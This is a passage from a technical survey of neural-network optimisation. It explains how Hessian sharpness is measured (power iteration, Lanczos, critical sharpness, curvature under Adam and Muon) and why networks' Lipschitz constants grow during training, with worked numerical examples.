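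The 2 × 2 matrix with 3 in both diagonal entries and 1 in both off-diagonal entries has eigenvalues 4, along (1, 1), and 2, along (1, −1). Multiplying it by the starting vector y = (1, 0) gives (3, 1), and the estimate of the top eigenvalue is 3. Rescaling the product to unit length gives y = (0.949, 0.316). The second product is (3.162, 1.897), and the estimate is 3.6. Rescaling again gives y = (0.857, 0.514), for which the estimate is 3.88. The error has fallen from 1 to 0.4 to 0.12. As with a weight matrix, the speed depends on the ratio of the top two values, here λ₂/λ₁. The error in this estimate is eventually multiplied by about the square of that ratio each round.

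In a real network, power iteration starts much further from the top eigenvector. A random unit vector in d dimensions overlaps with the top eigenvector by only about 1/√d, which is 0.00003 for a billion weights. If λ₂/λ₁ is 0.9, power iteration may need about 100 rounds before the top direction makes up half of the vector.

Ramasinghe and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting each measurement from the eigenvector found at the previous training step. They proved that the sine of the angle between successive top eigenvectors is at most (L_H/γ) · ‖Δθ‖, where L_H bounds how fast the Hessian changes with the weights, γ is the gap between the top two eigenvalues, and Δθ is the change in the weights. With this warm start, they needed fewer than five Hessian-vector products per training step on models with billions of parameters. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise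 Jacobian Alignment* (2024) reports one to three iterations for smaller networks. The bound becomes looser as γ approaches zero. If the top two eigenvalues swap order, the stored vector points along the eigenvector that is now second, and a few iterations may not be enough to realign it with the new top eigenvector.

### Lanczos and negative eigenvalues

Unlike power iteration, the Lanczos algorithm keeps all the vectors it generates. As described in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), it starts from a unit vector q₁. Step j computes z = Hq_j and records α_j = q_j · z. It then subtracts from z its components along all the vectors so far, records the remaining length as β_j, and divides z by that length to get q_{j+1}. After k steps, the α values form the diagonal of a small k × k matrix, and the β values fill the entries directly above and below the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this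 matrix approximate those of the Hessian, usually best at the two ends of the spectrum.

On the 2 × 2 matrix above, starting again from (1, 0), the algorithm finds α₁ = 3, β₁ = 1 and α₂ = 3 after two matrix-vector products. The small matrix is then the same as the original, so its eigenvalues are exactly 4 and 2.

Storing a hundred Lanczos vectors for a model with a billion weights takes 400 gigabytes of memory in single precision. Discarding old vectors saves memory, but rounding errors then let new vectors drift back towards old directions, which can produce spurious copies of eigenvalues. *HessFormer* (2025) reports that earlier tools could use only one GPU. It spreads the Hessian-vector products over several GPUs in one machine and applies Lanczos to a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

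Lanczos also helps when the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues. Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so if the eigenvalues range from −5 to 3, it converges to −5. That gives the right spectral norm, 5, but not the sharpness, 3. A second run on H + 5I, where I is the identity matrix, shifts the range to 0 to 8. This run returns 8, and subtracting 5 gives the sharpness.

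Near ties between the eigenvalues' absolute values are harder to notice. Power iteration converges only if one eigenvalue exceeds all the others in absolute value, as *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2021) points out. In the two-weight network at (0.1, 0.1), the eigenvalues are 1.99 and −1.97. Starting from (1, 0), power iteration still gives an estimate of only 0.93 after 50 rounds, because the positive and negative curvatures partly cancel in y · Hy. The length of Hy is 1.98 from the first round, so it is a better estimate of the spectral norm. Lanczos finds both eigenvalues with two Hessian-vector products.

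The spectral norm of the Hessian equals sharpness, its largest eigenvalue, unless a negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude. This seldom happens in small image classifiers. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) reports that the positive eigenvalues of the training-loss Hessian were invariably larger in magnitude than the negative ones. Large language models may differ. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found extremely large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, but the result is only indicative because the measurement used ten Lanczos steps, short passages of Wikipedia text and no reorthogonalization. Still, a study of language models should check the sign of the largest-magnitude eigenvalue before treating sharpness and the spectral norm as the same number. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), which studies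 fine-tuning, used Lanczos instead of power iteration for this reason.

### What changes the number

The top Hessian eigenvalue of the same network can differ by a factor of about 50 depending on whether it is measured on training or test data. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), Yao, Gholami and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly. When the network was trained with batches of 16 images, the top eigenvalue was 0.64 for the training loss and 32.78 for the test loss. With batches of 2,048, the values were 80.18 and 3,769.

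The loss function explains much of this gap. With two classes, the second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score difference is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to one class. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. The loss therefore has little curvature on training images that the network has fitted confidently, and much more on test images where its predictions are uncertain. The second derivative of squared error with respect to the output is the same for every example, so curvature can change quite differently during training under the two losses, even in similar networks.

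The sharpness estimate also depends on how much data is used. The full Hessian is the average of the Hessians of equal-sized batches, and the average of the batch sharpness values is at least the full-data sharpness. This holds because the batch curvatures along v, the top eigenvector of the full Hessian, average to the full-data sharpness, and each batch's sharpness is at least its curvature along v. For example, two batches with Hessians diag(4, 0) and diag(0, 4) each have sharpness 4, but the average Hessian, diag(2, 2), has sharpness 2.

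Using all the data can be slow. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019), 90 Lanczos steps on ResNet18 with ImageNet took about 20 hours. *Learning Rate Matters* found that a sample of about 500 training examples gave a stable estimate in its fine-tuning task, while *WinQ* (2026), which trains language models to work with low-precision weights, used 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). These sample sizes may not suit other models or tasks.

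Every Hessian-vector product in a measurement must use the same Hessian, whatever sample of data it is computed on. To keep the Hessian the same, *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* fixed the order of the data and the random seeds for data augmentation and dropout, which switches off random units during training. It also accumulated the products in double precision.

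With batch normalisation, the estimate depends on the order of the data and on whether the network is in training or evaluation mode. Training mode uses batch statistics, so multiplying the preceding weights by c leaves the output unchanged and divides the Hessian with respect to those weights by c². Doubling the weights, for example, cuts their curvature to a quarter. Evaluation mode uses stored statistics, which don't change with the weights, so this scaling doesn't hold. The two modes therefore define different losses with different Hessians, and a curve that mixes them can show a jump that training did not cause.

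Removing batch normalisation has no consistent effect on the Hessian spectrum. In *PyHessian*, Yao and colleagues found that it flattened the spectrum for a 20-layer residual network but led to sharper minima for networks with 32 and 38 layers.

The eigenvalues also depend on how the loss is defined. Summing the loss over 1,000 tokens instead of averaging it multiplies every eigenvalue by 1,000. Including a weight-decay penalty of ½γ‖θ‖² in the loss adds γ to each one. *Learning Rate Matters* measures the Hessian of the same loss used in training, which excludes the prompt tokens and averages over the rest.

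### Critical sharpness

Hessian-vector products are awkward to use with large language models even when there is enough memory. Fast attention routines such as FlashAttention typically lack the second derivatives that the products need, and iterative solvers can take hundreds of rounds. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) cite these problems in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs* to argue for a measure that needs less compute. Ramasinghe and colleagues' warm start partly addresses the problems, but it works best inside a training run, because published checkpoints can be thousands of steps apart, too far for the eigenvector from one to be a reliable starting point for the next.

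Kalra and colleagues measure critical sharpness along the optimiser's update direction Δ. They define it as 2/η_c, where the critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η at which moving the weights from θ to θ − ηΔ raises the loss. To find η_c, they double or halve a trial learning rate until the loss crosses its starting value, then repeatedly halve the interval that contains η_c. Each trial needs only a forward pass, with no gradient. Once the update direction is known, five or six passes usually suffice, though the first measurement can take more if the initial guess is poor.

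A quadratic approximation connects this to the Hessian. The change in loss is about

−η(Δ · g) + ½η²(Δ · HΔ),

which turns positive when η exceeds 2 divided by (Δ · HΔ)/(Δ · g). Kalra and colleagues call this last ratio directional sharpness. For plain gradient descent Δ = g, and the ratio is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The weights are the squared components of the gradient along the eigenvectors, so directional sharpness can't exceed the top eigenvalue. If the top eigenvalue is 100, all the others are 1 and a tenth of the gradient's squared length lies along the top eigenvector, directional sharpness is 10.9.

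Critical sharpness itself has no such ceiling, as the two-weight network shows.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Sharpness | Directional sharpness | Critical sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.75 | −1.25 | 1.22 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2.73 |
| (1.4, 1.4) | 3.88 | 3.88 | 3.96 |

At (0.5, 0.5), the gradient lies exactly along the eigenvector with negative curvature, so critical sharpness misses the direction of greatest curvature. At (1, 1), the curvature grows along the step, and the loss rises sooner than the quadratic approximation predicts. Near the minimum, all three measures nearly agree.

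Kalra and colleagues compared true and critical sharpness in four-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. When each step used the full data set, true sharpness rose gradually from the start, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the edge of stability. With batches of 500 or 5,000 images, both rose gradually. They also cite earlier work in which the critical learning rate reached 40 divided by the sharpness during a phase of falling sharpness, which puts critical sharpness at one twentieth of the true value. Critical sharpness detects the edge of stability well but is a poor guide to how fast sharpness grows before that point, at least in full-batch training.

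### Curvature measured for Adam and Muon

Most language models train with Adam, which divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of its typical gradient size. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, stability depends on the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2). Multiplying a vector by this matrix takes one ordinary Hessian-vector product and two rescalings. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9 and no weight decay, the stability threshold is 38/η instead of 2/η. In a GPT-style model with about 100 million parameters, Kalra and colleagues found that critical sharpness followed the preconditioned value through training but hovered below the threshold.

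Kalra and colleagues also measured critical sharpness on published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The checkpoints didn't include the divisors Adam uses to scale each weight's update, so they rebuilt these by computing gradients for 100 steps without changing the weights. They then averaged the critical learning rate over the next 100 steps. Their batches were about 60 times smaller than in the original training, which shifts the threshold, so the trends are more reliable than the absolute values.

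Muon, an optimiser that is spreading in language-model training, changes the geometry further. It decomposes the gradient G of each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and Σ their sizes, and steps along UVᵀ. Every direction present in the gradient thus gets a step of the same size, and the natural measure of a step D is its largest singular value, ‖D‖. To first order, a step of size η along UVᵀ lowers the loss by η‖G‖₊, where ‖G‖₊ is the sum of G's singular values. Weighing this decrease against the worst possible curvature gives the normalised generalised sharpness,

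S = max over ‖D‖ ≤ 1 of ⟨D, H[D]⟩ / ‖G‖₊,

where H[D] is the Hessian applied to D and the angle brackets add up entry-by-entry products. Its threshold is again 2/η.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, tracked S in language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters, trained with a version of Muon without momentum. S levelled off near the threshold of 2/η. They also measured the curvature along the step taken. With small batches, that curvature has a lower threshold of 2ρ/η, where ρ is the fraction of the first-order decrease that remains despite gradient noise. In the runs with 130 million parameters, this curvature approached its threshold before S approached 2/η.

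Because S involves dividing by ‖G‖₊, a rise in S may reflect a shrinking gradient and is not, on its own, evidence of a rising Hessian norm. For example, if the gradient halves and the Hessian stays the same, S doubles.

### Adding noise to the weights

A still simpler method perturbs the weights at random and records how much the predictions change. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every weight of a language model. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the difference between the model's next-token probability distributions with and without noise. They average this over a sample of 4,000 texts, with ten draws of noise for each batch.

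In theory, for small noise of standard deviation σ, the average divergence is about ½σ² times the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which describes the curvature of the model's own predictive distribution and does not use the true next tokens. The proxy therefore sums curvature over all directions instead of estimating the top eigenvalue, and experiments are needed to show whether it tracks the top eigenvalue in practice.

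Rofin and colleagues compared the proxy with the true top eigenvalue on Pythia-14m, a language model with 14 million parameters and public checkpoints. The two followed each other closely through pretraining. This supports the proxy for one small model, but they then used it on models with up to 8 billion parameters, more than 500 times as large, where nobody has compared the two.

One follow-up experiment by Rofin and colleagues did not fit their account. They continued training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. They expected the proxy to rise only in the decaying run, but it followed a similar, slightly downward path in both. They suspect this happened because the training data changed and the runs were short. They had no true eigenvalue to compare the proxy with, so the result doesn't show that the proxy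 failed.

### Adaptive sharpness and generalisation

All of these measures except critical sharpness and its Muon counterpart along the actual step look at directions the optimiser may never take, and the plain Hessian norm also changes when weights are rescaled between layers without changing the function. The adaptive Hessian corrects for rescaling by measuring each weight's movement relative to its size. It is

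diag(|w|) · H · diag(|w|),

so the entry for weights i and j is multiplied by |w_i| · |w_j|. In the two-weight network, the minima at (√2, √2) and (4, 0.5) have ordinary Hessian norms of 4 and 16.25. The adaptive Hessian has 4 in all four entries at both points, and its norm is 8 at both.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues used this matrix in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (June 2026). They trained populations of image classifiers with varied settings, kept those with a small training loss, and measured the generalisation gap as test loss minus training loss. They paired each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures. Whenever one network was lower than another on both measures in a pair, they checked whether its gap was also smaller. The contradiction rate is the share of these comparisons in which the gap was not smaller, so a pair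 with no predictive value would have a rate of about 50 per cent.

Two of the sharpness measures were the trace and the top eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian. The other two were finite-scale versions of these, which measure how much the loss changes when the weights move a substantial distance. The finite-scale trace used noise added to each weight, with a standard deviation of half that weight's size. The table gives contradiction rates for the top eigenvalue on CIFAR-10. VGG13 is a 13-layer convolutional network, and BN stands for batch normalisation.

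| Sharpness | Complexity | ResNet18 | VGG13 | ResNet18, no BN | VGG13, no BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | Product of layer norms | 55.3% | 54.1% | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Finite-scale | Product of layer norms | 30.5% | 31.4% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Top eigenvalue | Size of the weights | 4.4% | 13.0% | 33.0% | 59.0% |
| Finite-scale | Size of the weights | 3.6% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Top eigenvalue | Size of the scores | 2.6% | 8.4% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
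| Finite-scale | Size of the scores | 1.9% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The top row combines measures closely related to the Hessian norm and the product bound, the two quantities most often tracked during training, and it does worse than chance in all four settings. Without batch normalisation, a network that was lower on both measures usually had the larger gap. Replacing the eigenvalue with the finite-scale measure improved results in every column, and Cheng and colleagues found that this mattered much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. A second derivative describes the loss immediately around the weights, and the loss half a weight's length away can be quite different.

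The size of the scores, measured on a fixed set of inputs, was the most reliable quantity to pair with the eigenvalue. When Cheng and colleagues pooled networks of four architectures, pairing it with the finite-scale eigenvalue gave a contradiction rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for the size of the weights. This result may be partly mechanical, because the gap is a difference in loss, not accuracy. Doubling every score leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the loss on misclassified test images, so networks with larger scores tend to have larger gaps even when they make no more mistakes.

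No pair of measures worked well for a WideResNet (a residual network with wider layers) trained without batch normalisation on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The lowest contradiction rate was 27.7 per cent, and the finite-scale measures did no better than the ordinary ones when paired with the size of the scores. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would lower this rate or whether generalisation in this setting depends on something other than sharpness and complexity.

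## Why Lipschitz constants rise during training

A network's Lipschitz constant near its training data usually starts small and becomes much larger during training. Khromov and Singh measured this growth on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 training signals, each 40 numbers long, in ten classes. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, using cross-entropy loss, until the gradient had almost vanished. With 256 hidden units, the sampled lower bound grew 63-fold and the product bound 66-fold, averaged over four runs. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the product bound 10-fold.

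Even in the wider network, with 65,536 units, the starting Lipschitz constant did not largely determine the final one. Theories of very wide networks often assume that training leaves them close to a linear approximation around their initial weights, in which case the starting constant might largely determine the final one.

Growth is fast at first and then slows. In one run of the narrower network, the lower bound was 0.37 before training, 3.8 after 2,000 epochs, 9.9 after 10,000 and 19.4 after 50,000. From epoch 2,500 onwards it followed a power law with exponent 0.46, so doubling the training time raised it by about 38 per cent. A power law keeps growing more and more slowly without ever levelling off, although Khromov and Singh describe the curves as seeming to saturate.

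Larger networks show the same trend. ResNet50's sampled bound was still rising late in training, even after the learning rate had fallen to a hundredth of its initial value. The sampled bound of a vision transformer also rose during training on ImageNet, although this curve comes from one run and 50,000 images.

The choice of loss affects the size of the Lipschitz constant more than its upward trend. In networks trained on MNIST1D with squared error, the constant also rose throughout training, and it ended slightly lower than with cross-entropy. The comparison of sizes is shaky because the learning rates were 0.001 for squared error and 0.005 for cross-entropy according to the experimental details, but equal according to the caption.

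The optimiser made a larger difference. Khromov and Singh compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on small random batches of examples. Adam produced much higher bounds, even when they measured each network at the end of its training, after 1,100 epochs for Adam and 83,000 for SGD.

Training also reversed the effect of depth. Among untrained networks with 64 units per layer, deeper ones had smaller sampled bounds. After training, the bound increased with each layer beyond the second, roughly as the square of the depth. The initial weights are therefore a poor guide to which of two architectures will be steeper after training.

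### Different labels on nearby inputs

A classifier that gives different answers at two nearby inputs has to change quickly somewhere between them. MacDonald and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on the input Jacobian. Suppose the network's output is within a distance ℓ of its target at every training input. Then for any two training inputs x and x′ with targets y and y′,

largest Jacobian norm at a training input ≥ (‖y − y′‖ − 2ℓ) / ‖x − x′‖ − V.

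The two outputs can each be off by at most ℓ, so they are at least ‖y − y′‖ − 2ℓ apart. Dividing this by the distance between the inputs gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The term V is the most that the Jacobian changes within a small ball around any training input. The bound includes V because the steepest point may lie between training inputs, where the sampled maximum misses it.

For example, let the targets be 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so that targets for two different classes are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and let the two inputs be 0.5 apart. We ignore V for now. An untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has ℓ = 0.95, so the bound is negative and holds trivially. After training reduces ℓ to 0.3, the bound is (1.41 − 0.6)/0.5 = 1.6. It is 2.6 at ℓ = 0.05 and 2.8 for a perfect fit. If the Jacobian varies by up to 0.4 near the training inputs,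 each of these bounds falls by 0.4.

With cross-entropy, the bound applies to softmax's output probabilities. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so a slope of 2.6 in the probabilities requires a slope of at least 5.2 in the scores that go into softmax.

The theorem assumes that the training inputs are dense enough that, with high probability, small balls around them cover the whole data distribution. MacDonald and colleagues proved that this holds for several kinds of distribution, including the output of an image generator fed uniform random noise. The radius of the balls shrinks roughly as (log N / N)^(1/d), where N is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the data. With 50,000 examples in 20 dimensions, this factor is still about 0.66, so the balls can be wide and V can be large enough to cancel the bound. The version without V always holds for the Lipschitz constant itself,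 so fitting the labels forces the constant up even when the theorem doesn't guarantee a rise at the training inputs.

Two observations fit this explanation. MacDonald and colleagues report that, in networks without batch normalisation, scaling the inputs closer together makes the Jacobian norm grow faster. Adding training examples tends to bring differently labelled inputs closer together. When Khromov and Singh increased the training set from 100 to 4,000 signals, the sampled bound after training rose about fourfold, in proportion to the number of examples to the power 0.37.

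As ℓ approaches zero, though, the bound levels off at ‖y − y′‖/‖x − x′‖. The need to separate labels therefore explains why the Lipschitz constant rises while the network is learning them, but not any growth after the fit is nearly perfect.

### Scores that keep growing

Cross-entropy loss is one reason the Lipschitz constant keeps growing later in training. With two classes, an example whose correct score leads by a margin m has a loss of log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.127 at m = 2, 0.018 at m = 4 and 0.0003 at m = 8. Once the network classifies every example correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss and doubles the Lipschitz constant. This remains true however large the scores become, so no finite weights minimise the loss.

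However, the slope of the loss with respect to m shrinks roughly as e^(−m) for large m. If gradient descent acted on the margin directly, the margin would therefore grow only as the logarithm of training time, gaining about 0.7 with each doubling. The power-law growth on MNIST1D is faster, which suggests that the network was still bending its function around difficult examples as well as enlarging its scores.

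Squared error has no such reward, because overshooting the target raises the loss. In the two-weight network from the first section, the Lipschitz constant stops at 2 once the output matches its target. Khromov and Singh therefore take the growth under squared error as evidence that cross-entropy does not fully explain it.

Weight decay counteracts both kinds of growth by continually shrinking the weights. In a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay reduced the sampled bound, with some noise, and so did stronger dropout.

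### How far the weights can travel

Another argument depends on the length of training, not on what the network learns. Suppose gradient clipping or some other mechanism keeps every gradient's norm at or below B, and the learning rate never exceeds η. Each step then moves the weights by at most ηB. If the output at any input changes by at most C times the change in the weights, the difference between the outputs at two inputs can grow by at most 2CηB per step, or 2CηBT over T steps.

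Khromov and Singh divide this by r, the largest distance between two inputs, and conclude that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to BηT. The division is valid only for inputs a distance r apart. With C = B = 1, η = 0.01 and T = 1,000, two outputs can move apart by 20. For inputs 10 apart, that adds at most 2 to the average slope between them, but for inputs 0.1 apart it could add 200. The argument therefore limits how far outputs can spread across the whole input domain, but does little to limit the steepest slope. C can also grow during training. And because BηT gives only an upper bound, the Lipschitz constant can grow but doesn't have to.

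The formula is still useful for describing the trend. Khromov and Singh evaluated it for a network with six hidden layers trained on MNIST1D, and its values followed a similar course to the measured bounds. They also offer it as an explanation for Adam's steeper solutions. The weights travelled much further under Adam than under SGD, and the total distance followed a similar curve to the Lipschitz bounds. Both optimisers used the same nominal learning rate, but their step sizes can still differ because Adam rescales every gradient.

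If a network behaved linearly in its weights, its largest Jacobian norm could rise by at most the distance between the initial and final weights times a mixed second derivative, which measures how fast the Jacobian changes as the weights move. For the network with 256 hidden units, Khromov and Singh measured this derivative before training at 470 of the 4,000 inputs and found a maximum of 4.7. The sampled bound rose from 0.37 to 24.2 in that run, so under the linear approximation the weights must have moved at least (24.2 − 0.37)/4.7, or about 5.

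### What each training step does to a layer's norm

Distance alone can't explain growth, because a step of a given length can raise a layer's norm, lower it or leave it unchanged. Luo, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks*, model these effects for SGD. They treat training as a smooth downhill motion with random noise added, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. If K is the spectral norm of one layer's weight matrix, its relative change over a short time dt is

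dK/K = (μ + κ) dt + λ · dB,

where dB is a small random displacement with one component per weight. One training step corresponds to a time equal to the learning rate.

The drift μ depends on G, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix. Let v be the unit vector that the layer stretches most, and u the unit vector in the direction of the result. Then μ = −uᵀGv/K, which is positive when the average gradient descent step increases the stretch along v and negative when the step reduces it. If μ stayed at 0.05 with a learning rate of 0.001, 39,000 steps would multiply the layer's norm by e^1.95, or about 7.

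The diffusion term λ is the component of the batch noise along the same direction. It moves the norm up or down at random, which makes runs differ without changing the average norm.

The noise-curvature term κ, by contrast, can never be negative. Noise in other directions tends to increase the norm whichever way it points. For example, changing the upper-right entry of the matrix diag(2, 1) from 0 to either 0.2 or −0.2 raises its norm from 2 to 2.013. The effect is stronger when the two largest singular values are close together. The same change to diag(2, 1.9) raises its norm from 2 to 2.064, an increase nearly five times as large.

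The layers' growth rates add up, because the product bound multiplies their norms. Starting from K(0), the expected product bound at time t is

K(0) · exp(total drift up to t) · exp(total noise-curvature effect up to t),

where each total runs over all layers. A network of five layers whose norms each grow by 50 per cent sees its product grow 7.6-fold.

Luo and colleagues tested the model on a convolutional network with five layers of weights, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs in batches of 256, or about 39,000 steps, although the caption to their main result gives 30,000. They recorded the gradient of every example in each batch, estimated the noise from the differences between them, and computed the product bound that the equations imply. The computed curves closely followed the measured ones, and continued to do so with a range of additions to the training procedure, including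 batch normalisation, label smoothing and adversarial training.

The test is weaker than the word "prediction" suggests, because the model's gradients came from the same run whose norms it was meant to reproduce. A method that is given every training step should be able to reconstruct the result. The agreement shows that the approximations, including the assumptions that the noise is Gaussian and unrelated between layers, cause little error in this network, but not that anyone could forecast the growth before training.

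The product bound did not always rise over the first 50 steps. In the model, the drift can have either sign, and the bound falls whenever a negative drift outweighs the upward effect of the noise-curvature term. The drift was typically about ten times as large as that term. In a randomly initialised layer, the most stretched direction has no particular connection to the task, so the first gradients may well weaken it.

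Batch size mainly affects how much runs differ. The model implies that, for large batches, the variance of the product bound across runs is inversely proportional to the batch size, and measurements with batches of 32 to 384 examples were consistent with this. Luo and colleagues conclude that batch size affects only this variance. But in their equations κ is also proportional to the noise variance, so larger batches should also weaken the upward push.

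### Growth near convergence

In the same model, growth continues after the network has fitted its training data. As the loss approaches zero, the average gradient vanishes, and the drift with it. If gradients still differ between batches, κ remains positive and continues to increase the norms. Luo and colleagues conclude that the expected product bound grows without limit. Luo's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, includes this account under the heading "Unbounded growth near-convergence".

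To look for this late growth, Luo and colleagues trained the five-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 344,370 steps (1,766 epochs) without regularisation. By the end it classified 99.996 per cent of the training images correctly, but only 68.5 per cent of the test images. κ rose quickly at the start, fluctuated widely, declined steadily and then stayed roughly constant. The product bound was still rising slowly when the run ended.

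The experiment supports slow growth that lasts far beyond the point where most people would stop training, but it doesn't establish that the growth is unlimited. As the probability a network assigns to an example's correct label approaches 1, that example's gradient shrinks, and so do the differences between batches. The product bound grows without limit only if κ falls slowly enough that its total over time is infinite. The argument also assumes that λ can vanish while κ stays positive, although both come from the same noise. This is possible if the remaining noise does not act along each layer's most stretched direction, but the derivation doesn't show that this happens.

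All of these results concern the product bound. The late rise on MNIST1D is better evidence that the function itself keeps getting steeper, because the sampled lower bound also rose there.

### Why wider networks can end up smoother

Adding weights does not necessarily produce a steeper function. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of different widths on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Width is the number of channels (separate filters) in the first layer, and later layers scale with it. The table gives the sampled lower bound on the Lipschitz constant after training, from one run at each width.

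| Width | Number of weights | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

The network with 38,870 weights has the largest sampled bound in the table. The network with 609,080 weights has almost 16 times as many weights, but its bound is only a seventh as large.

This pattern mirrors double descent, in which test loss falls, rises to a peak and falls again as networks get larger. The peak tends to occur at the interpolation threshold, where the network is just large enough to fit all its training data. For these networks, the threshold should fall between widths 11 and 12, by the rule of thumb that it occurs where the number of weights equals the number of examples. Khromov and Singh found similar peaks in the Lipschitz bounds of fully connected networks and vision transformers,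 and with squared error as well as cross-entropy. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* reported the connection at about the same time, using a quantity closer to the average Jacobian norm.

The usual explanation is that smoothness depends on how much freedom a network has left after fitting the data. A network well below the threshold can't fit every example, so its function doesn't need all the sharp turns that a perfect fit would require. A network at the threshold can only just fit every example, and the examples almost completely determine its behavior between them. A much larger network can fit the same examples in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find one of the smoother ones.

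Khromov and Singh connect this to the test loss through the variance between networks trained from different random starts. They proved that this variance is at most

3(A² + C²) · S + a constant,

where A is the Lipschitz constant of the average of the networks, C² represents the typical squared constant of a single network, and S is the mean squared length of the test inputs. In their squared-error runs on MNIST1D, the variance produced the peak in test loss, while the remaining part of the loss hardly changed with width. The inequality is loose and works in one direction only. A large Lipschitz constant allows the networks to disagree but doesn't force them to.

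An intervention by Khromov and Singh gives some further support. When they capped the product of the layer norms, the peaks in the test loss and the Lipschitz bounds both shrank.

Differences in training time may explain part of the pattern. Training stopped once the gradient became small or after a maximum number of epochs, so networks of different widths could train for different lengths of time. Since the Lipschitz constant grows during training, a wide network that converges early has less time to become steep. The second fall is also not universal for the product bound, which began to rise again at the largest widths in fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D with cross-entropy.

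### Label noise

Wrong labels should make a network steeper as long as it can fit them, because they give nearby inputs different targets. When the network can no longer fit them, the effect may reverse. Khromov and Singh give the example of labels that are +1 or −1 at random, regardless of the input. A network too small to memorise these labels minimises squared error by returning zero everywhere, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of zero.

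They tested this idea by training convolutional networks of 15 widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0 and 100 per cent of the labels shuffled. At a given width, the sampled bound tended to rise with the share of shuffled labels, then fall once there was too much noise for the network to memorise. Wider networks could memorise more noise before the bound fell. At every noise level, the bound peaked at an intermediate width, and the peak moved to wider networks as the noise increased. The widest networks fitted even fully random labels with a smoother function than narrower ones did.

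Luo and colleagues found a different result on MNIST, where the product bound of a fully connected network fell steadily as the share of random labels rose from 0 to 1. They explain the fall by assuming that random labels pull the network in directions that cancel out on average. If a fraction ε of the labels is random, the drift is multiplied by 1 − ε and κ by (1 − ε)². For example, if drift alone would raise the product tenfold with clean labels, it would raise it by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, with half the labels random.

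Training length is a more plausible explanation for the disagreement than lack of capacity, which is unlikely because the MNIST network had about 535,000 weights for 60,000 training images. Early on, wrong labels mostly dilute the signal from the correct ones, which slows the growth of the norms. If the wrong labels stay fixed across epochs, the network can eventually memorise them. Their effects then no longer cancel out, and fitting them requires steep slopes. Khromov and Singh trained for 1,000 to 20,000 epochs, long enough for many of their networks to reach that stage. The two studies also measured different quantities, the sampled bound and the product bound. Nobody has yet resolved the disagreement by tracking both bounds on the same noisy data from the first epoch to full memorisation.

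## Why loss curvature rises, and where it levels off

Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, also rises as a network trains. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, it often stops rising at a level determined by the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues showed this in 2021 with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set, so it has no sampling noise.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs under squared error. At a learning rate of 2/600, its sharpness dipped briefly and then climbed until the network classified 99 per cent of the photographs correctly. This climb is called progressive sharpening. In a VGG network trained on all of CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to approximate continuous descent, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

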